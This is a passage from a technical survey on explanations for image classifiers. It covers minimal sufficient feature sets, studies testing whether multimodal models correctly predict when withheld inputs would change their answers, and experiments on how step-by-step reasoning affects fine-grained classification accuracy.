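Whether an explanation meets the definition depends on how the classifier would label other images, most of which it has never processed. Meeting the definition therefore takes much more than a short list of good reasons.

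### An example with four features

A hypothetical classifier checks whether an image has each of four features, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. It labels the image "A" if it has $a$ and at least one of $b$ and $c$, and "not A" otherwise. The query image has all four features, so its label is "A".

| Features held fixed | Sufficient for A? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ | No | $b$ and $c$ could both be missing |
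| $b, c$ | No | $a$ could be missing |
| $a, b$ | Yes, and minimal | The label is A with or without $c$ and $d$ |
| $a, c$ | Yes, and minimal | The label is A with or without $b$ and $d$ |
| $a, b, c, d$ | Yes, but not minimal | $d$ can go, and so can either $b$ or $c$ |

A full feature list is always sufficient in this sense because it leaves nothing free to vary, but it doesn't show that $d$ is irrelevant.

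A feature is necessary if changing it alone would change the label. Only $a$ is necessary here, because $c$ preserves the label if $b$ is removed, and $b$ preserves it if $c$ is removed. Checking the features one at a time would therefore find only $a$, which is not sufficient by itself. The difference between necessity and sufficiency affects how to interpret tests that edit a cited feature out of the picture to see whether the answer changes, as in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025). If a model cited $a$ and $b$, removing $b$ would not change the answer, even though the explanation was a correct minimal sufficient set.

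A contrastive reason instead gives what would have to change for the label to be different. In the example, removing $a$ would change the label, and so would removing $b$ and $c$ together. Any change that alters the label must break both minimal sufficient sets, as each of these does.

### Why the answer depends on the candidates

With more than two classes, a sufficient set has to rule out every other class. In the earlier cat example, a long coat ruled out the Siamese and dark paws ruled out the Birman, so the minimal sufficient set for "Ragdoll" contained both. Removing the Birman from the candidates would make a long coat sufficient on its own, and removing the Siamese would do the same for dark paws.

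Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, express this condition mathematically for networks whose last step is linear, as it is in most image classifiers. Each class gets a score, a weighted sum of feature values between 0 and 1 plus a constant. For a rival $k$, let $d_{kq}$ be the chosen class's weight on feature $q$ minus the rival's, and $c_k$ the chosen class's constant minus the rival's. If the features in $S$ keep their values $v_q$ from the query image and all the others vary freely, the chosen class's lead over $k$ can fall as low as

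$$m_k(S)=c_k+\sum_{q\in S}d_{kq}\,v_q+\sum_{q\notin S}\min(0,\,d_{kq}).$$

The last sum uses the worst-case value of each free feature, which is 0 if the feature favours the chosen class and 1 if it favours the rival. The set $S$ is sufficient if $m_k(S)>0$ for every rival.

Suppose coat length $L$ and paw darkness $D$ are both 1 for the cat in the query image. "Ragdoll" scores higher than "Siamese" by $2L-1$ and higher than "Birman" by $2D-1$. Fixing only the coat length keeps the lead over "Siamese" at 1, but the lead over "Birman" could fall to $-1$ if the paws turned white. Fixing both features keeps both leads at 1.

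Each label added to the model's options is another alternative that the evidence must rule out. Adding a label can therefore make a sufficient set of features insufficient, but cannot make an insufficient set sufficient. Readers can't tell whether a feature list is minimal unless they know which labels the model had to choose from.

### How programs find minimal sufficient sets

The idea is older than multimodal language models. According to Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Procedure without Judgment*, Shih and colleagues explained classifiers with such sets in 2018, calling them "prime implicants", a term from logic. Ignatiev and colleagues called them abductive explanations in 2019, and Darwiche and Hirth called them sufficient reasons in 2020. Anchors, a method also from 2018, relaxed the requirement by looking for if-then conditions that nearly always fix the label. It estimates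 how often they do so by sampling altered inputs.

The deletion algorithm is a simple way to find a minimal sufficient set. It starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn, discarding a feature only if the remaining ones are still sufficient. In the example with four features, trying $d$, $c$, $b$ and $a$ in that order leaves $\{a,b\}$, while trying $b$ before $c$ leaves $\{a,c\}$. The result is always minimal, but a different order might have led to a set with fewer features.

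Checking sufficiency is the computationally demanding part. With $n$ features that are each present or absent, a program that knows nothing about the classifier's structure may have to try $2^{\,n-|S|}$ combinations of the features outside $S$. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that this computational burden has led researchers to look for simpler models for which the calculation is feasible. Hoarau and colleagues avoid it by using the linear last step, but their features are the activations of individual neurons, which rarely correspond to anything with a name, such as pointed ears.

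For ordinary image classifiers, researchers have mostly approximated the smallest sufficient evidence using regions of the image. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches. They blurred or blacked out some patches and counted the remaining set as sufficient if the classifier's score for its original label was at least 90% of its score for the whole image. A set was minimal if no smaller part of it reached that threshold.

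Trying every combination of the 49 patches would take too long, so a beam search tests only some of them. It starts with several single patches that a saliency map rates as important, adds promising patches to each, keeps the highest-scoring combinations, and repeats until one reaches the threshold. Ten patches or fewer, at most about a fifth of the picture, were enough for 80% of the 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Choosing patches by saliency alone achieved this for only about half of the images.

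Some images had several minimal sets, like the example with four features. It is unclear how many did, because the paper's two summaries conflict. In one, the widest search found an average of 1.87 non-overlapping sets per image, and two was the most common number. In the other, 79% of images had only one set, and 18% had two to five sets with no patch in common. The 18% rises to 31% if the sets can share one patch.

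Shitole and colleagues arranged the sets in a diagram called a structured attention graph, which also shows how far the score falls when a patch is removed. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account of this work, describes a user study in which people predicted how a classifier would respond to partly covered images that had several explanations. They were right 57% of the time on average without the diagrams and 86% with them. Ordinary heat maps made no significant difference. Someone who sees only one minimal set may wrongly conclude that covering part of it will change the label.

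These sets meet a weaker condition than the definition requires. The classifier keeps its score when the rest of the image is blurred, but it might not if the rest showed a different animal. Like a saliency map, a set of patches shows where the evidence is but not which feature there mattered.

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, applied the same 90% rule to irregular image segments instead of square patches, then named the segments as body parts by matching them with similar, labelled photographs. This produces sets such as bird head, bird wing and bird beak. The names were right for about 84% of segments on average. But even correct names are not sufficient evidence for the class, although the pixels were, since every bird has a head, wings and a beak. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that one such explanation may hold for several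 classes.

### What a verbal request leaves out

All of these methods run the classifier repeatedly on altered inputs. A model given the feature-list prompt receives one query image and writes one answer. It never receives an image of the cat with the same coat but different eyes, and the prompt doesn't make it check whether the label would stay the same after such a change. The AI judge in that experiment didn't check this either, because none of its nine criteria measures sufficiency.

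The instruction is also ambiguous, because the listed features might be enough for the model to give the label again, for a reader to choose the label from the candidates, or for an expert to confirm the class. A model that recognised the Ragdoll from its face could list "long coat, dark paws", which would be enough for a reader but might not have influenced the model's own answer.

Arunkumar and colleagues let language models test sufficiency, though on text instead of images. A program with nine rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's requests based on ten features, such as the tool the agent was trying to use and whether the data included passwords. The researchers showed the models one request and the decision, but not the rules. The models had thirty turns to try altered requests or check whether a given set of features was sufficient, and then had to name a minimal sufficient set. Because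 there were only 124,416 possible requests, the researchers could compute every correct answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, named a minimal sufficient set in 58% of 120 trials. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, did so in 16%. Flash-Lite's answers were sufficient 94% of the time, so it usually failed by including unnecessary features. The larger Claude Sonnet 5 scored 50%, mainly because it often broke the required answer format. Of its valid answers, 92% were correct. The deletion algorithm, using the same tool, solves every case with ten checks.

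The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, telling the models to drop any feature that could be removed without changing the decision. Haiku rose to 75% and Flash-Lite to 43%. Describing the procedure helped a good deal, but every model in the study had the checking tool, so the results don't show how much the sentence would help a model that can only look at a photograph and write a list.

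Training a small Qwen model on 2,000 runs of the deletion algorithm worked well only for the program used in training. The model found a minimal set 92% of the time for that program, but only 48% of the time for three others. Its answers for those three were still sufficient in 94% of cases, so most of its failures came from including more than was needed.

Asking for a minimal answer can make explanations worse when there is no way to test the answer. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, studied the contrastive version of the request. They had seven models make predictions from short descriptions, for example predicting from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. They then asked each model to change the description so that it would have predicted the opposite, and ran the model on the changed description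 to check whether its prediction flipped.

When the prompt asked for such a change, the models' changes reversed the income prediction 97.1% of the time on average, but were usually far larger than necessary. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, only 36.3% worked, because the models made their edits too small. Across all three datasets, the models found a smallest possible change in 2.9% of cases with the first prompt and 14.9% with the second. This suggests that asking for the smallest sufficient set of evidence could likewise produce lists that are too short, though nobody has yet shown this for images.

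### Testing what models claim is sufficient

The most direct test with multimodal language models comes from Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They withheld part of the input, asked the model whether the missing part would change its answer, and then supplied it. They tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families on four tasks:

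- choosing a film's genres from a plot summary and a poster, for 300 films;
- deciding whether a mathematical function is even, odd or neither from its formula and its graph, for 384 functions;
- calculating the maximum flow through a network from a table of numbers and a drawing, for 128 networks;
- answering 55 multiple-choice questions about driving scenes from six camera views, which the researchers split into two sets of three.

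In the film task, for example, the model might receive only the plot summary. In a single reply, it named the genres, stated which genres it would name if also given the poster, and chose between saying that the summary settled the genres and saying that the poster would change them. In a separate run, the model received both the summary and the poster, and the researchers compared its new answer with the earlier reply. They did the same with the poster first and the summary withheld. The comparison did not consider whether the genres were correct, so a model could be wrong about the film and still predict its own answer perfectly.

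The table gives the median percentages across models and withheld inputs.

| Task | Answers the model predicted would change | Answers that changed | Inputs the model called insufficient | Changed answers where it had called the input insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6 | 70.1 | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Even or odd function | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Maximum flow | 0.0 | 34.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
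| Driving scenes | 1.8 | 28.7 | 16.5 | 58.6 |

In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and withheld input, more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, no answers changed. The models did best on the driving questions, where they had called the input insufficient for more than half of the answers that later changed. In the film task, they had called the input sufficient for about 86% of the answers that changed.

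On the two mathematical tasks, the second version often changed the models' answers even when they had predicted no change, because they read text better than pictures. The prediction was reasonable in one sense, since the formula and the graph contain the same information.

The models rarely labeled an input insufficient, and how well that label predicted a changed answer varied by task. On the driving questions, the answer changed in a median of 100% of the cases labeled insufficient, compared with 28.7% overall. On film genres, it changed in 77.6% of such cases, not much more than the 70.1% for all inputs.

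Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what they would have answered from each one alone. On films, the models claimed that the plot summary alone would have produced the same genres in 77.4% of cases, but it did so in only 45.1%. For the poster, the overall rate they claimed was almost exactly right (36.9% against 36.5%). On the driving questions, they said the first set of cameras would have been enough in 71.7% of cases, slightly below the actual 80.9%. Models therefore tend strongly to overstate how often partial evidence is enough when they predict the effect of something they haven't seen, but they do so less consistently when they look back at evidence they have.

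### How much of the gap comes from the method

The prompt's wording accounts for part of the gap. The standard prompt instructed the models to repeat their answer if the missing input would not change it, and described this as "the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". A model could follow this cue without using the poster, so the researchers tried four other wordings on two of the open models, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B.

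Removing the cue raised the median predicted change on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%. The other three wordings gave figures between 9.7% and 20.9%. In fact, 68.8% of these two models' answers changed, so removing the cue closed more than a third of the gap between predicted and actual change. The alternative wordings produced 64 comparisons across the four tasks. The models predicted too little change in 52 of these, the right amount in eight, and too much in four.

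The 70.1% figure also depends on a strict rule for film genres, which counted an answer as changed if the model added or dropped a single genre. The researchers tried looser rules on the eight open models, measuring overlap as the number of genres in both lists divided by the number in either. When lists with an overlap of at least three quarters counted as the same, 62.9% of answers changed. With a threshold of one half, 22.1% changed, still more than the 0.4% the models predicted. Most of the changes were small revisions to the list.

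A harder problem is that the genre lists changed even when the evidence stayed the same. For the open models, switching from a plain request for genres to a prompt that also asked for a self-report changed a median of 59.8% of the answers based on a single input. The main comparison takes its first answer from the longer prompt and its second from the plain one, so some of the change it measures could come from the switch. With the plain prompt for both, 60.6% of answers changed, still far above the predictions.

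This rules out the change of prompt as the explanation, but a model that changes its genre list so easily might do so whenever anything new appears in its context. Javadov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this general sensitivity from the effect of the information in the restored input. Adding a poster from an unrelated film would help measure the sensitivity. Under the strict definition, though, the instability itself counts against a claim of sufficiency, because sufficient evidence would fix the answer regardless of irrelevant additions.

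The instability is also relevant to whether asking for an explanation affects the label. The self-report prompt reduced the open models' performance by a median of 3.6 points, and by 18.4 points on maximum flow when both inputs were present. As with reworded questions, most of the changes in individual answers are not visible in the scores. On film genres, the models' scores always changed by less than nine points, but more than half of the answers changed.

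The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning in all the main runs. When they turned it on for the two smallest Gemma models, the gap stayed almost the same, but they didn't test the two commercial models with it on.

The study tested whole inputs, such as a poster or a set of three camera views, rather than single visual features. Choosing film genres resembles image classification when the model has only the poster, though a film can have several genres. The driving questions test whether a model can identify which views it needs, and the other two tasks are mathematical. A model that wrongly treats a plot summary as enough to determine a film's genres may also wrongly treat a long coat and dark paws as enough to identify a cat's breed, but the study doesn't establish that.

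### Do the features a model lists suffice?

In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers follow a rule the models themselves state about a single visual feature, colour. They took outline drawings of objects and plain shapes and coloured between 0% and 100% of each. They asked five models what share of an object's pixels must be a given colour, such as red, for the object to count as that colour. They also asked what colour the object in the picture was. An answer followed the model's rule if it named the colour when the coloured share was at or above the model's stated minimum, and "white" when it was below.

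GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a strong typical colour, like an apple. In one example, it set the threshold at 50%, described the apple as predominantly white, and still answered "red". The model estimated the coloured share accurately when asked, so poor perception doesn't explain the inconsistency. The models followed their rules more often with plain shapes, which have no typical colour.

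Once more than 55% of an object was coloured, the models named the colour almost every time, so they must have broken the rule mostly by calling objects below the threshold red or blue. The stated amount of colour was generally sufficient for the label, but much less would do. For objects in their typical colours, most of the models' answers named the colour when only 20% of the drawing had it.

The 173 people in the study also applied colour words well below their stated thresholds. Those who stated a threshold at the start said 60% on average but switched to the colour word at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people's known tendency to overestimate how much of a picture a colour covers. Unlike the models, people behaved the same way with apples as with plain shapes.

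*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether one model's words are enough for a second model. The first model described the shapes in four panels, and the second used only those descriptions to decide which shape matched the first one. Its accuracy was similar to that of a model looking at the picture, so the descriptions contained most of the shape information that the first model could use. However, the researchers used full descriptions and didn't try to shorten them.

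*Believing without Seeing* (2025) uses an existing measure called simulatability, which assesses whether an explanation contains enough evidence to justify the model's answer. A program first masks every mention of the answer so that the explanation can't score well just by repeating it. The measure doesn't test whether the same explanation would support a rival class equally well, or whether a shorter one would suffice.

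Researchers could check a feature list from a classification test more strictly by giving it to a second model, along with the labelled examples and candidate names but not the query image. If the second model chose the same label as the first, they could delete one feature at a time and see whether it still chose that label. For example, "long coat, dark paws" should lead it to choose "Ragdoll", but neither feature alone should. Passing this test would show that the list is minimal and sufficient for the second model. To show the same for the first model, researchers would have to give it new images that keep the long coat and dark paws but vary everything else about the cat.

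## Asking for step-by-step reasoning

A step-by-step prompt, also called a chain-of-thought prompt, asks the model to write out its reasoning before it gives the label. This method became popular because it improves language models' answers in mathematics and coding, where the answer depends on intermediate results that the model can write down. It is less clear what intermediate results a model needs to tell one gull species from another. In several experiments, open models that reasoned first were worse at naming closely related classes. But the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depended on the prompt used for comparison and on how the researchers read the answers.

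### How the request differs from similar ones

A model asked for step-by-step reasoning should use it to find the label, so it may consider several candidates and reject some, whereas a free-text justification supports one label. For the cat in the earlier example, the model might write: "The coat is long, so this isn't a Siamese. White paws would point to a Birman, but these are dark. It must be a Ragdoll." A prompt that asks for a justification before the label can produce similar text. The free-text format that Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues tested used this order and reduced accuracy by almost nothing.

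In a "describe, then classify" prompt, the user asks the model to describe the image before considering any label. The description may omit the detail needed to tell two labels apart. For example, "a fluffy cat with blue eyes on a sofa" fits both a Birman and a Ragdoll. If the user puts the two steps in separate prompts, the model may have to choose the label from the description alone.

Reasoning models write out their working without being told to, because their developers trained them to produce long reasoning before the final answer. A prompt can't always prevent this. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) told the reasoning model R1-OneVision to give only an answer, but it still wrote out its reasoning.

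### More text, more claims

Step-by-step reasoning usually makes more claims about the image than a short justification does, and any of them can be wrong. If each claim has a probability $p$ of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in $n$ claims is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each claim in an explanation has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 9% for three claims and 37% for fifteen. Real errors aren't independent, since a model that has misidentified the breed may misreport several features to match. But longer reasoning still gives a model more opportunities to invent something.

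*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) examined how such errors affect the answer, using CHAIR, a test of whether models mention objects that aren't in the picture. Answers were more likely to include invented objects when the reasoning did, and almost never included them when the reasoning didn't. The pictures themselves may explain part of this link, since a cluttered scene could cause errors in both places. CHAIR also counts whole objects, such as a chair or a dog, whereas an explanation of a flower's species is more likely to get a detail wrong, such as the number of petals.

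### Five open models on aircraft, flowers, cars and pets

Zhu and colleagues tested five open models from 2024 and 2025 on four collections of closely related classes. The models had to name the class without a list of candidates. One prompt asked for the answer alone, and the other asked for reasoning and an answer in separate tags. The table shows each model's average accuracy with the two prompts, then the change in percentage points on each collection when the model reasoned first.

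| Model | Average, answer only | Average, step by step | Change on pets | Change on cars | Change on flowers | Change on aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 60.5 | 55.9 | +10.0 | −25.8 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | +9.7 | −7.4 | −4.7 | −11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.7 | 51.8 | +9.9 | −6.1 | −14.8 | −12.3 |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 28.9 | 26.8 | +2.3 | −1.6 | −7.2 | −1.9 |
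| InternVL3 8B | 29.3 | 25.9 | +5.2 | −5.7 | −13.1 | +0.3 |

Average accuracy fell by 2.1 to 5.9 points for all five models when they reasoned first. On the pets collection, however, all five did better, and the three Qwen models gained about 10 points each. This contradicts the researchers' statement that accuracy falls consistently across all four collections.

The wording of the question may explain the gain. One of the prompts that Zhu and colleagues published asks for the pet's "species", which is literally "cat" or "dog", but the correct labels are breeds. If the test used the same word, a model that answered immediately might often stop at "dog", while one that first described the ears and coat would be more likely to name a breed.

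Another study's results fit this guess. *Fine-R1* (He, Geng and Peng, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL 7B on some of the same breeds. The model chose the right breed from a short list 91.9% of the time, but named it in only 33.6% of its replies to an open question. It could evidently recognise many breeds that it didn't name.

The scoring may also have made the losses on the other collections look larger than they were. Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the official name or if the official name contained it, so "Audi" is correct for "Audi A5 Coupe 2012", but "Audi A5 Coupe 2011" is wrong. If reasoning led a model to give a more specific name with one wrong detail, the model could lose credit that a vague answer would have earned. The rule can also reject correct flower names, because "Datura stramonium" and "thorn apple" are the same plant but share no text. The researchers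 also took the step-by-step answer only from inside its tags, so a model that left out the tags could lose credit for a correct label.

### Training on short and long reasoning

Zhu and colleagues argue that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, and they tried to show this by training Qwen2-VL 2B on four labelled images per class. They used reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes several replies to each question and a program scores them. If reply $i$ gets the score $s_i$, its advantage is

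$$A_i=\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score of all the replies to the same question and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

The researchers first rewarded the model only for correct labels and the required format. Its reasoning soon became shorter than before training, while its accuracy rose. The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to write the least text that earned the reward.

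The researchers then added a reward for reasoning of a set length. Accuracy fell on every collection as they raised the required length from 0–20 characters, a few words at most, to 60–80. Eighty characters is still only one short sentence, so the experiment doesn't test the paragraphs that step-by-step prompts often produce. A model rewarded for length may also pad its reply with words irrelevant to the label.

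Another experiment tested whether better reasoning would help. The researchers gave GPT-4o each training image with its correct label and asked for up to 100 words of reasoning that led to that label. They trained one copy of Qwen2-VL 2B on this reasoning and another on the labels alone. The copy trained on reasoning averaged 72.0%, compared with 80.2% for the copy trained on labels.

Most of the difference comes from cars, where the scores were 80.0% and 52.3%. On the other three collections, the averages were 80.2% and 78.6%. The choice of which weights to train mattered more than the reasoning did. For both copies, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. When they instead updated all the model's weights, training on labels alone gave an average of 55.6%.

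GPT-4o had the label before it wrote, so its text justified that label, though it was written as reasoning. Training on this text could teach a model to argue for a known breed, but not necessarily to decide between two. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues found a comparable loss, and their training explanations used features detected in each image.

After reinforcement fine-tuning, the choice of prompt hardly mattered. Models trained with the answer-only and step-by-step prompts differed by 0.2 points on aircraft and 0.1 on cars. In the researchers' final method, which rewarded reasoning of at most ten characters, the step-by-step prompt did slightly better (86.5% against 85.2%). Ten characters fit only a word or two, so this isn't evidence that reasoning helps. But the results suggest that the step-by-step prompt doesn't inherently cause the loss of accuracy seen in untrained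 models. Training both shortened the reasoning and gave the model practice with the reply format, and either change could have closed the gap.

### An open question did better than either

Lawrence and colleagues found that their models did worse when told to give only the name, which seems to show that extra text helps. But they also found that forcing the models to start reasoning step by step lowered accuracy, which seems to show that extra text hurts.

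Both comparisons start with an open question, such as "What is the species of bird in this image?" To force reasoning, the researchers began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage correct after the model matched its own reply to a class name.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-VL: birds | Qwen2.5-VL: flowers | Llama 3.2: birds | Llama 3.2: flowers | InternVL3: birds | InternVL3: flowers |
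|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 47.72 | 63.22 | 46.96 | 51.16 | 13.81 | 32.52 |
| Open question | 59.88 | 78.03 | 49.59 | 62.24 | 18.47 | 37.50 |
| Open question, reply starts "Let's think step by step" | 54.93 | 70.16 | 39.87 | 39.22 | 19.11 | 30.82 |

The two results are compatible because the open question lets the model reply with a name, a sentence or a short description, whichever its training makes most likely. An instruction to give only the name rules out any useful text, while the forced opening makes the model reason even when it would otherwise have named the bird at once.

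Whether step-by-step reasoning lowers accuracy therefore depends on the prompt it is compared with. With it, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 5 to 8 points lower than with the open question, but about 7 points higher than with the name-only prompt. Llama 3.2 did worse with step-by-step reasoning than with either prompt. Lawrence and colleagues also tried opening the reply with "First," or with a sentence about splitting the problem into steps. Averaged over the three openings and both collections, accuracy was 8.0 points lower than with the open question for Qwen2.5-VL, 15.2 points lower for Llama 3.2 and 2.4 points lower for InternVL3.

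These figures also make it less certain how much of the loss in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues came from the reasoning itself. Both teams tested the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL on the same flower collection. When the prompt changed from answer-only to step-by-step reasoning, the model's score fell by 15 points in the study by Zhu and colleagues but rose by 7 in the one by Lawrence and colleagues. The studies used different prompts and scoring methods. Zhu and colleagues required tags and compared the text of the answer with the official name, whereas Lawrence and colleagues had the model match its own reply to the list of names.

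### Why reasoning might lower accuracy

Step-by-step reasoning seems to help most when the model has plenty to work out after it has read the picture. In *Look Light, Think Heavy*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 ordinary models on 12 kinds of image task. Step-by-step prompts lowered average performance by 4.8% on counting objects, 4.6% on locating them and 3.3% on questions that require outside knowledge. They raised it by 6.1% on mathematics, 2.9% on science and 4.9% on questions about several images.

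The gain with several images could matter for few-shot classification, where the prompt also contains labelled examples. Jin and colleagues observed that models tended to describe each image and then reason from the descriptions. Zhu and colleagues showed their models only the query image, as did Lawrence and colleagues, so their results don't rule out a similar benefit when a model has examples to compare.

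One popular explanation for the losses is that the model relies less on the image as its own text grows. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one, and they sum to 1, so more weight on some tokens leaves less for others. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found on four benchmarks that attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own text kept rising. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) artificially lengthened a model's reasoning and found that the model's attention moved from the image towards the user's instruction.

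The written reasoning shows a similar change. Jin and colleagues divided each piece of reasoning into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model rechecked the image or questioned its own logic. The model rechecked the image steadily less often as the reasoning went on, and it questioned its logic most often around the middle.

The shift in attention is well documented, but it may not cause the errors. Because attention weights sum to 1, the image's share will tend to fall as text accumulates, even if the model has already extracted everything it needs from the image. The shift also doesn't easily explain the experiment on reasoning length. Accuracy was already falling at eighty characters, or roughly twenty tokens, when attention to the image would usually still be near its peak.

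Putting a visual judgement into words may also replace it with a rule that is too general. For example, a model might correctly identify a Ragdoll with white front paws when answering directly, but get the breed wrong after writing "white paws, so a Birman". In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in six tasks from psychology in which deliberation makes people perform worse. Step-by-step prompting lowered models' performance on visual recognition, on learning statistical patterns implicitly, and on classifying items by a pattern that has exceptions. According to the paper, it preserved or improved performance on tasks where verbal thinking helps people.

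That makes the explanation plausible for species and breeds, but the evidence from image classification is weak. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues made models state general rules in an if-then format, and average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. But their tests had at most four classes, so a crude rule would often have been enough.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that once a model has misdescribed a part or a texture, it tends to build on the error instead of returning to the image. This is likely, because the model conditions every later token on the mistake. Jin and colleagues found that faulty reasoning about visual information caused more than 80% of the errors in logic puzzles. When they split mathematics and logic problems into smaller questions, models scored about 20 points lower on the ones that required the image than on those they could answer from text alone. Naming a flower takes fewer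 steps than solving a puzzle, so early errors may do less damage in classification.

Finally, the model may reach the right label but be marked wrong. Lawrence and colleagues checked this by having people mark the species named in a sample of ordinary free replies. When a reply clearly named a species on the list, Qwen2.5-VL picked out the right name 98% of the time, InternVL3 93% and Llama 3.2 79%. Llama also lost the most from the forced openings, so poor extraction may account for part of its loss. Extracting the answer is probably harder when the reasoning mentions several species, and a 512-token limit could have cut some of the reasoning off before the answer. But extraction worked so well for Qwen2.5-VL that errors in it probably don't explain that model's whole loss.

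The effect nearly vanished in a test where the answer was easier to identify. He and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL 3B a short list of names to choose from, and adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its accuracy from 74.68% to 74.79%. They counted a reply as correct if it included the right name, which may have favoured longer replies. If they searched the whole reply rather than just the final choice, any reasoning that mentioned every option would have counted as correct.

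Format and scoring therefore probably explain much of the reported losses. Early mistakes are a likely cause of the rest, but none of these studies isolates their effect in a classification task.

### Teaching a model to compare candidates

He and colleagues obtained much better results by training their model, Fine-R1, to describe the image, list up to four likely classes, compare them and then choose one. A detailed description usually lacks this comparison, which directs the model to the features that separate the candidates.

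They took one image per class and had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, write the reasoning. Its prompt included the correct label, as GPT-4o's did in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, but also a list of visual features found in that image. The researchers kept sampling until the reasoning led to the right class, then checked the results by hand. They used the remaining 404 examples to train smaller Qwen models.

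A stage of reinforcement learning followed. For each image $x$, the researchers chose a similar-looking image $x_{\text{neg}}$ from another class. If the model writes a reply $o$ to a question $q$, the ratio

$$\frac{P(o\mid q,x)}{P(o\mid q,x_{\text{neg}})}$$

shows how far the reply depends on the picture. A ratio near 1 means that the model would have been about as likely to write the same text for the look-alike. Training rewarded correct answers and also pushed the model to respond differently to the two images.

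The researchers trained on 60% of the classes in six collections and held back the rest. The table compares Fine-R1 with other ways of training the same 3B model. In these tests, the model chose from a list of names.

| Training | Classes used in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Labels only | 81.4 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning, but no worked examples | 71.5 | 71.1 |
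| Fine-R1 | 89.0 | 81.4 |

Training on labels helped with familiar classes but hurt with new ones, while Fine-R1 improved on both by more than 9 points. Rewarding the model for correct answers after reasoning, without first showing it good examples, made it worse on familiar classes. According to He and colleagues, this happened because the small model could not produce useful reasoning on its own.

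The worked examples seem to have produced most of the improvement. On open questions, they raised the 3B model's score for naming the right class, or something close to it, by 13.3 points, and all the reinforcement learning together added about 3 more. When the researchers repeated the procedure on openPangu-VL 7B, a model from another family, the examples raised accuracy from 71.8% to 82.8%, and the reinforcement learning added only 0.1 points.

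To find out what had changed inside the model, He and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify bird species from the model's internal representation of the image. The classifier was 84.3% accurate for the original model and 85.0% for Fine-R1, so Fine-R1 had hardly any more visual information. Its knowledge of how bird species are related hadn't noticeably changed either. The researchers conclude that the training taught the model to apply knowledge it already had.

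Fine-R1's gain is good evidence that reasoning need not harm fine-grained classification, but the written reasoning may not have caused it, because Fine-R1 also learned from a larger model's selection of features and from pairs of similar images. Training another copy on the same features and pairs, but without reasoning in its replies, would separate these effects. The lenient scoring could also favour a model that lists its candidates, although Fine-R1 improved on a separate measure of how close in meaning its answer was to the correct name.

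### Spreading the reasoning over several prompts

Developers can divide the work among several prompts instead of training a model to reason differently. *MARIC* (2025) describes a system that uses one model in several roles. The model first looks at the whole image and writes three prompts about different aspects of it, such as colour or background. It then answers each prompt separately. Finally, the system prompts it to check the descriptions for inconsistencies and choose a label.

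The researchers tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, mostly on broad categories. The table gives the accuracy of its 13B version.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects in unusual conditions | Weather | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.6 | 86.2 | 21.7 | 52.9 |
| Step by step | 88.0 | 75.2 | 81.1 | 49.4 |
| MARIC | 93.5 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 56.3 |
| MARIC without the separate descriptions | 93.4 | 89.4 | 84.5 | 52.9 |

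MARIC did best of these on all four collections, but removing its three descriptions made little difference on the first three. Most of the benefit there must have come from the opening overview and the instructions in the final prompt. Some of the gain over direct answers also reflects a baseline below chance on the weather test, where the model scored 21.7% and random guessing among the four classes would score 25%. On the skin cancer test, which is balanced between two classes, every result in the table is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

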